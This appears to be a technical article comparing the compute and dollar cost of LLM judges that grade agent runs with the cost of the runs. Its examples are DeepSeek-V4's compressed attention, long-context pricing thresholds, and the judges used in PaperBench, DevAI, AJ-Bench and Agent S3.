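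A single judge call takes about as much arithmetic as the run it judges, but costs only 15% as much in dollars. The judge call takes 28 quadrillion operations. An agent on the same model with perfect caching takes 27 quadrillion, since it also processes each token of its record once. The agent costs much more because cached input is billed at every step and because decoding uses the chips less efficiently than prefill.

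The longer the run, the more work the judge does for every token it writes. After 100,000 tokens of input, the dense model needs 402 billion operations to write one token, 2.9 times as many as with almost no input. It also has to fetch the entire cache from memory for each token. Over 20,000 reasoning tokens, these fetches total about 720 terabytes, including the cache's growth as the judge writes. At a memory speed of 8 terabytes per second, the fetching alone would take 90 seconds. Chips can share the model's weights among requests processed together, but they have to fetch each run's cache separately.

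### How DeepSeek-V4 shortens the history

Newer models avoid much of this work. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes two of them in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), both with a context window of one million tokens. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and V4-Flash has 284 billion, but each uses only a fraction of them for any one token. N is therefore 49 billion for V4-Pro and 13 billion for V4-Flash. During training, DeepSeek also uses the same network to generate trajectories and judge them against rubrics.

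Most layers alternate between two kinds of attention. In the first kind, Compressed Sparse Attention, the model merges the cache entries of every 4 tokens into one. A small component called the indexer scores all the merged entries for relevance to the current token. The model then computes full attention only for the highest-scoring entries, 1,024 in V4-Pro and 512 in V4-Flash. At the last token of the imagined run, the indexer would score 25,000 entries, and V4-Pro would compute full attention for about 4% of them.

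The other kind, Heavily Compressed Attention, merges every 128 tokens into one entry and uses all of the entries, only about 780 for the whole run. Both kinds also use the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, since recent text usually matters most.

DeepSeek compares V4 with its previous model, V3.2, which already had sparse attention. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per token and 10% as much cache as V3.2. For V4-Flash, the figures are 10% and 7%. The cache is about 2% as large as one with 8 keys and 8 values of size 128, the layout of the dense model above. At 2%, the 33 GB for the imagined run would shrink to about 0.7 GB.

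Attention work still grows quadratically, because for every token the indexer scores the entire compressed history and Heavily Compressed Attention uses all of its entries. But each earlier token adds far less work. The published layer settings allow a rough estimate of this work, excluding the fixed amount for the selected entries and the latest 128 tokens.

| | Dense 70B model | V4-Pro | V4-Flash |
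|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per token apart from attention | 140 billion | 98 billion | 26 billion |
| Added by each earlier token | 2,620,000 | 185,000 | 105,000 |
| Position where the two are equal | 53,000 | 530,000 | 250,000 |
| Attention's share in reading 100,000 tokens | 48% | 9% | 17% |

Attention compute equals all other compute at a shorter run length in V4-Flash than in V4-Pro, because V4-Flash uses so little compute outside attention. For both models, the compute for reading a 100-step run is close to proportional to its length, and the quadratic term becomes important only at several hundred steps. The operation count overstates the compute for some of the remaining attention, because the indexer calculates with 4-bit numbers.

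### A model built for reading more than writing

The successor that DeepSeek released in September reduces the computation for attention further. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), only the first indexer in the upper half of the model searches the whole history. The later ones search at most 16,384 positions that the first one selected. Increasing the context from 4,000 tokens to a million raises the number of operations for writing a token by only a quarter. The main cache takes up 890 bytes per token, or 89 MB for the imagined run.

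The model also uses 8 billion parameters per token for reading and 16 billion for writing. It can skip most of the upper layers while reading because it derives their main cache from the output of the lower ones. This lowers the computation for judges in particular, since they read much more than they write. The agent in the imagined run writes 30,000 of its 100,000 tokens, while a judge reads all 100,000 and writes 2,000. Excluding attention, the judge would do about 80% as much arithmetic as the agent.

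A small cache also costs little to store. DeepSeek keeps the main cache for at least 72 hours, compared with five minutes or one hour at Anthropic. An evaluator could run the judge the next day and still have it reuse the agent's record.

DeepSeek's chatbot already reuses a conversation this way. It appends a special token to the conversation to get a small decision from the model, such as whether to search the web. Previously, a separate small model made these decisions and had to process the whole conversation itself.

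But reuse is not exact in V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek doesn't keep the uncompressed entries for the latest 128 tokens for long. If they are missing, the model recomputes them from those 128 tokens alone, although an exact result would require going further back, so the results depend slightly on where the cached part of the prompt ends. DeepSeek found that this barely affected the quality of responses. It could still change a close verdict, so an evaluator who measures how often verdicts flip should include cached calls in the test.

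### Accuracy at a million tokens

Compression would be little use to a judge if the model missed the decisive step. DeepSeek tested V4 at a million tokens on MRCR, which measures how well a model retrieves information from its context, and on CorpusQA, which DeepSeek considers closer to real use. The scores are out of 100.

| Model and reasoning effort | MRCR | CorpusQA |
|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash, none | 37.5 | 15.5 |
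| V4-Flash, high | 76.9 | 59.3 |
| V4-Flash, max | 78.7 | 60.5 |
| V4-Pro, none | 44.7 | 35.6 |
| V4-Pro, high | 83.3 | 56.5 |
| V4-Pro, max | 83.5 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 76.3 | 53.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, max | 92.9 | 71.7 |

V4-Pro did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro and worse than Claude Opus 4.6. On MRCR, accuracy was stable up to 128,000 tokens and then visibly declined. At 1,000 tokens per step, the decline would begin after about 128 steps. DeepSeek let its own coding and search agents run for up to 500 steps and 512,000 tokens, so a judge reading their longest runs would go well past 128,000 tokens.

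Reasoning made a much larger difference here than in OSWorld-Pro, where it added 4 to 7 points. Without reasoning, V4-Pro's MRCR score was almost 39 points lower than at high effort, and V4-Flash's CorpusQA score fell by about three quarters. A judge that answers without reasoning is the cheapest kind, but it may therefore be unreliable on very long records, even if they fit in the context window.

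This is also where the attention savings matter most. With a million tokens of context, the dense model would need about 20 times as many operations to write a reasoning token as with a short input, while V4-Pro would need about 3 times as many. Neither benchmark asks a model to judge an agent, though, and a run full of near-identical commands and error messages could be harder to search than the inputs in either benchmark.

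### Who charges more for long inputs

Prices follow this growth only loosely, as the table of late-2026 prices shows. The last column gives the cost of judging a 300,000-token record in one call that returns a 2,000-token verdict.

| Model | Threshold | Input per million tokens | Output per million tokens | One verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 272,000 | $10, then $20 | $50, then $75 | $6.15 |
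| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 200,000 | $2, then $4 | $12, then $18 | $1.24 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 100,000 | $0.10, then $0.50 | $0.50, then $2.50 | $0.16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | none | $4 | $20 | $1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | none | $4 | $20 | $1.24 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | none | $8 | $40 | $2.48 |

OpenAI applies the same multiples to the smaller GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and also doubles the rate for cached input. Google's Flash models have no threshold. Puter's *Gemini API Pricing* (2026) lists a single rate at any prompt length for Gemini 4 Argon, which launched in October. That rate doubled on December 1, when an introductory offer ended.

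In 2025 Anthropic also charged twice the input rate and 1.5 times the output rate for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 when a request exceeded 200,000 tokens, including cached tokens. It dropped the surcharge with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in March 2026, while OpenAI and Google still had theirs (Willison, 2026).

These prices jump at a threshold, although compute rises smoothly with length. In an example from the cloud-cost company CloudZero, a GPT-6 request with 20,000 tokens of output costs $3.72 with 272,000 tokens of input and $7.10 with 280,000, because the higher rates apply to the whole request. An evaluator whose record is slightly over the threshold can save almost half the price by cutting a few long tool outputs.

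A flat rate is easier to explain for a model like V4-Pro than for a dense one. When the input grows from 9,000 to 900,000 tokens, the average work per token rises 8.7-fold on the dense model but only about 1.8-fold on V4-Pro. Anthropic may have similarly efficient attention, or it may let short requests subsidise long ones. We can't tell which from the price alone. We also can't tell the reason for OpenAI's surcharge, which could reflect compute, scarce memory or what customers will pay.

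A price threshold raises the relative cost of judging more when only the judge crosses it. Suppose GPT-6 Astra produces and judges a 300-step version of the imagined run. If the agent keeps its full history, its last 27 calls also cross the threshold, and the run costs $60 instead of $52. The cost of judging rises from 6% to 10% of the cost of the run. If the agent summarises its history every 50 steps, it stays well below the threshold and the run costs about $18. The judge still has to read the full record, so the surcharge raises the cost of judging from 17% to 34% of the cost of the run.

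## PaperBench, DevAI and Agent S3: judging cost compared with run cost

Judging an OSWorld-Pro run cost between 8% of what the run cost and several times as much, even though the judge read each step only once. Other judges check the agent's finished work against a list of requirements or compare several attempts at the same task, rather than going through the run step by step. Their cost therefore depends on the number of requirements or attempts.

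### PaperBench: a call for every requirement

In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked AI agents to reproduce the results of 20 papers from the machine-learning conference ICML 2024 from scratch. An agent had a GPU and up to 12 hours, and had to submit code with a script that reruns the experiments. The evaluators then ran the script on a fresh machine and gave the code, log and results to a judge.

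Each paper has its own rubric, which Starace and colleagues wrote with one of the paper's authors. The rubric is a tree in which broad aims branch into narrower ones, and the judge marks only the narrowest requirements, each as pass or fail. One of these is that the code sorts a reward signal into 32 bins in a particular way. The final score is a weighted average. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these narrowest requirements, or about 416 per paper on average.

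PaperBench's judge grades each requirement in a separate call. According to the main text, the prompt includes the full rubric, but the published prompt has only the requirements that come before the one under review, along with the paper, clarifications and the agent's files. If the files don't fit in the judge's context window, an extra call ranks them by relevance and the judge reads at most the top ten. GPT-4o then extracts the pass or fail from the judge's answer.

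Grading one submission takes about 50 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens. For a rubric of average size, that is 120,000 input tokens and 4,800 output tokens per requirement.

A 12-hour run by an agent based on OpenAI's o1 costs an average of $400 in API charges. The table compares this with the judges' costs. F1 measures how closely a judge agrees with experts who graded partial replications of five papers by hand, and random grading scores 0.49.

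| Judge | Cost per submission | Share of run cost | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | $8 | 2% | 0.59 |
| o3-mini | $66 | 17% | 0.83 |
| o1-mini | $72 | 18% | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | $120 | 30% | 0.73 |
| o1 | $830 | 2.1 times | 0.84 |
| Human expert, 12 hours at $100 | $1,200 | 3 times | – |

When o1 judges its own runs, judging costs twice as much as running. If the average price per token is the same for both, the agent's $400 run uses about 25 million tokens in 12 hours, and the judge uses about twice as many. As a judge, o1 costs more than twelve times as much as o3-mini, but its F1 is only 0.01 higher. GPT-4o costs nearly twice as much as o3-mini and is clearly worse. Starace and colleagues chose o3-mini as the judge for their main results.

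All of these models are old. At late-2026 list prices, the same number of tokens would cost about $12 on GPT-5.6-Luna and $480 on GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Why the bill follows the rubric

The PaperBench judge reads the files the agent left behind, not the agent's trajectory. The context window limits how much of those files it can read in one call. A longer run may leave more code, but once the files fill the window, the extra code doesn't add to the judge's input.

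Starace and colleagues let o1 run for 36 hours on a few of the papers. If API charges grow in proportion to time, such a run costs $1,200. Grading the final result would still cost around $66, so the judging cost would fall from 17% of the run cost to less than 6%.

The number of requirements ranges from 69 in the shortest rubric to 1,963 in the longest, of which 1,815 check whether particular experiments ran. At o3-mini's average of 16 cents per requirement, grading with the shortest rubric would cost $11, or 3% of the cost of a $400 run, and grading with the longest would cost $312, or 78%. With o1 as the judge, grading with the longest rubric would cost about $3,900, nearly ten times as much as the run.

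PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper version of the benchmark, skips the rerun and keeps only the requirements about code, which are 44% of the total. Grading costs about $10 per paper, 85% less than for the full benchmark. The cost per requirement falls from 16 cents to about 5, probably because the prompts no longer include the log of the rerun. Starace and colleagues expect the runs to take half as long, which would reduce their cost to $200 each. Judging would then cost 5% as much as the run.

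The saving comes with lower accuracy. o3-mini is least accurate when judging code, with an F1 of 0.72 compared with 0.94 for checking results. o1's scores on the two versions also correlate only weakly, at 0.48.

An evaluator could also cut the cost of the full version by caching the prompt. The paper and the files come before the requirement, so if all the files fit in the context window, nearly all of the input can come from the cache. The published costs are token counts multiplied by list prices, apparently without a cache discount. At the price ratios of the imagined run, caching would reduce the bill by about three quarters. It would save much less on a large submission, because the judge then gets a different selection of files for each requirement.

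Starace and colleagues also tried bundling requirements, as Microsoft does with its composite evaluators. They merged everything below the third level of the tree, and the judge gave each merged branch a score between 0 and 1. On one submission, this cut the cost tenfold and barely changed the score. They call the result preliminary and say the method worked poorly in other cases.

Many of the calls also have predictable results. A submission without the rerun script automatically fails every requirement about execution or results, which make up 56% of the total, so a program can mark those without calling a model. Even with a script, o1's 12-hour runs scored 4.5% on execution and 0.0% on results, so most calls about these requirements only confirm a failure. An evaluator could skip more of them if the rubrics recorded which requirements depend on which. Starace and colleagues suggest adding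 this information, though to improve the rubrics rather than to save money.

### The bill for a complete evaluation

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article by the EvalEval Coalition on Hugging Face, estimates that evaluating one agent on all 20 papers costs about $9,500. The runs cost $8,000 and grading with o3-mini costs $1,320. The rest is GPU time, which comes to $360 at the article's own rate of $1.50 an hour, so the total should be $9,680. Judging makes up 14% of that. Grading with o1 instead would cost $16,600 and make up two thirds of the total.

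The article also estimates that repeating the evaluation eight times would cost more than $75,000. Judging would account for the same share of the total, because every new run produces a new submission to grade. PaperBench scores vary enough to make repetition worthwhile. On the paper with the longest rubric, which is also the most expensive to grade, three o1 runs scored 21%, 0% and 29%.

### DevAI: the same money, eleven times the wait

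DevAI, a benchmark from *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), has much shorter lists of requirements. Its 55 small AI development tasks have 365 requirements in total, or six to seven per task. One task is to build a program that recognises emotions in speech, and one of its requirements is that the accuracy appears in a particular file. Three agent systems, MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands, attempted every task using GPT-4o, with 30 minutes for each.

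Zhuge and colleagues compared a plain judge, which decided from the material it received, with an agentic judge. The agentic judge mapped the project's files, then read up to five that seemed relevant to the requirement before deciding. The table shows how closely each judge agreed with the consensus of three human experts when neither judge could see the agents' trajectories.

| | Plain judge | Agentic judge |
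|---|---|---|
| API cost | $29.63 | $30.58 |
| Time | 11 minutes | 118 minutes |
| Agreement on MetaGPT | 84.2% | 88.5% |
| Agreement on GPT-Pilot | 65.3% | 83.9% |
| Agreement on OpenHands | 60.4% | 90.4% |

The costs were almost equal because the plain judge didn't select its context, so every prompt included irrelevant text, whereas the agentic judge made more calls with less text in each. Five calls with 2,000 input tokens each cost as much to read as one call with 10,000. But the five calls take longer if each has to wait for the one before, as when the judge has to choose a file before opening it. This probably explains most of the difference in time.

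The agentic judge was clearly better value on GPT-Pilot and OpenHands. The two judges were close on MetaGPT, but that system met only 22% of the requirements, so a judge that marked every requirement as unmet would have agreed with the experts 78% of the time.

More steps didn't always make the agentic judge better. Zhuge and colleagues tried adding a code search, a planning step and a memory of earlier verdicts, but each one lowered agreement on OpenHands, and they left all three out of the final design. With the memory, one wrong verdict could lead to others.

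The judged runs cost $1.19 per task with MetaGPT, $3.92 with GPT-Pilot and $6.38 with OpenHands. Over 55 tasks, that is $65, $216 and $351, or $632 in total. Zhuge and colleagues don't specify whether the $30.58 judging cost covers one system or all three, but they compare it with the cost of human evaluation for all three, which suggests it covers all three. If so, judging cost 5% as much as the runs. If it covers only one system, judging all three would have cost about 15% as much.

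Caching would raise the ratio of judging cost to run cost today. An average OpenHands run used 1.25 million input tokens and only 8,457 output tokens, and its $6.38 cost matches full price for all of the input. If nine tenths of the input had come from a cache at a tenth of the price, the run would have cost about $1.30. Caching would have saved much less on the judge, whose prompts were short and varied.

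### What later agentic judges report

The agentic and ordinary judges cost the same in DevAI partly because the projects were small and the ordinary judge was wasteful. Later agentic judges have cost much more than ordinary ones; the verifier in *VeriCUA* used about ten times as many tokens.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, tested how much access to tools helps a judge when the model stays the same. They collected 516 records of agents that searched the web, changed files and databases, or edited office documents. For the last two groups, they also recreated the computer's state as the agent had left it, so that the judge could inspect it. With tools, F1 rose from 59.0 to 72.4 for GPT-5-mini at low reasoning effort and from 64.5 to 77.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The best judge without tools, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75.0, below DeepSeek-V3.2 with tools, so better access to the evidence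 can make up for a weaker model.

Additional reasoning helped less reliably. GPT-5-mini with tools reached 76.0 at medium effort but only 73.8 at high effort, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did about as well without reasoning as with it. Giving the judge more tool turns, however, raised F1 in every type of task tested, with the largest gains when the limit was low. An evaluator with a little extra money for an agentic judge should therefore probably spend it on more tool turns before more reasoning.

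Shi and colleagues give no dollar costs, but they limited their main comparison to two models with tools, citing budget constraints. Tokens are only part of the expense. For the office documents, they replayed every run on its own rented cloud machine before the judge could start. An evaluator who sends a finished record to a model doesn't have to do this.

### Agent S3: choosing the best of ten runs

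A judge can also improve an agent's results by choosing among several attempts. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2026) had their agent, Agent S3, attempt each task in the OSWorld benchmark ten times. The judge then chose one attempt as the final result.

To make ten long runs comparable, a model first turns each one into a short narrative by comparing the screenshots before and after every action, as SeekJudge's Condense agent does. The software marks where any click landed and enlarges the area around it so the model can check whether the click worked. The judge then receives all ten narratives, along with the first and last screenshots from each run, and picks the best run in a single call.

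With GPT-5 in every role, a run cost $0.72 on average, writing a narrative of it cost $0.11, and comparing ten runs cost $0.03. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues conclude that judging costs about a fifth as much as running. That figure compares the cost of one run with the cost of one narrative plus the ten-run comparison, $0.14 in total. For a whole task, the ten runs cost $7.20 and judging them costs $1.13, or 16% as much.

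This assumes that the $0.11 is for judging one run, which the paper doesn't state outright. If it covered all ten runs, judging would cost 2% as much as the runs. But Agent S3 makes about 35 model calls per run, so judging each step would have to cost about 0.03 cents, which is too little for GPT-5 to read two screenshots.

The costs of runs, narratives and comparison all grow in proportion to the number of attempts, so judging's share stays at 16% whether there are four attempts or forty. That share could change if the judge didn't compare all the attempts in a single call. In a knockout format, where the winner of each pair meets the next attempt, the judge reads 2(n − 1) narratives for n attempts instead of n. For ten attempts that is 18 instead of 10, which adds only about two cents but takes nine calls in sequence. Comparing every attempt with every other would mean reading n(n − 1)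 narratives, which would cost about $0.27 for ten attempts and more than $7 for fifty. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested the knockout format with two to five attempts, and it never did better than the single call.

The narratives are the expensive part of judging, but they also helped the judge choose better runs. With ten GPT-5 Mini runs per task, the judge's selections solved 60.2% of tasks when it read narratives and 56.0% when it read screenshots directly. The judge could view only 50 screenshots per task, or five per run.

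Comparing the runs also worked much better than scoring them one at a time. GPT-5 Mini solved 49.8% of tasks on average with a single attempt. Having a judge score each of ten runs separately and choosing the highest-scoring one raised this to only 50.4%.

For GPT-5, choosing from ten runs raised the success rate from 62.6% to 69.9%. The cost per task rose from $0.72 to $8.33, nearly all of it for the additional runs.

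### Cheap and expensive judges for cheap runs

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues then used a small open model, Qwen3-VL-30B, as the agent and varied the judge models. The agent again made ten attempts per task, and the average success rate without a judge was 33.3%. The table shows the share of tasks solved when a judge chose among the ten attempts.

| | Qwen3 compares the runs | GPT-5 compares the runs |
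|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 writes the narratives | 40.9% | 49.4% |
| GPT-5 writes the narratives | 44.7% | 51.5% |

Even with the agent's own model as the judge, success rose by 7.6 points. Using GPT-5 only for the comparison, which cost $0.03 per task in the all-GPT-5 experiment, added another 8.5 points. Using GPT-5 for the narratives as well, which cost $1.10 in that experiment, added 2.1 points.

With a cheap agent, the choice of which model writes the narratives can decide whether judging costs more than the runs. Suppose Qwen3 costs a tenth as much as GPT-5 for the same work, so ten runs cost $0.72. If GPT-5 does all the judging, the judging costs $1.13, or 1.6 times as much as the runs. If Qwen3 writes the narratives and GPT-5 only compares them, judging costs about $0.14, a fifth as much as the runs, and still delivers 16 of the 18 points.
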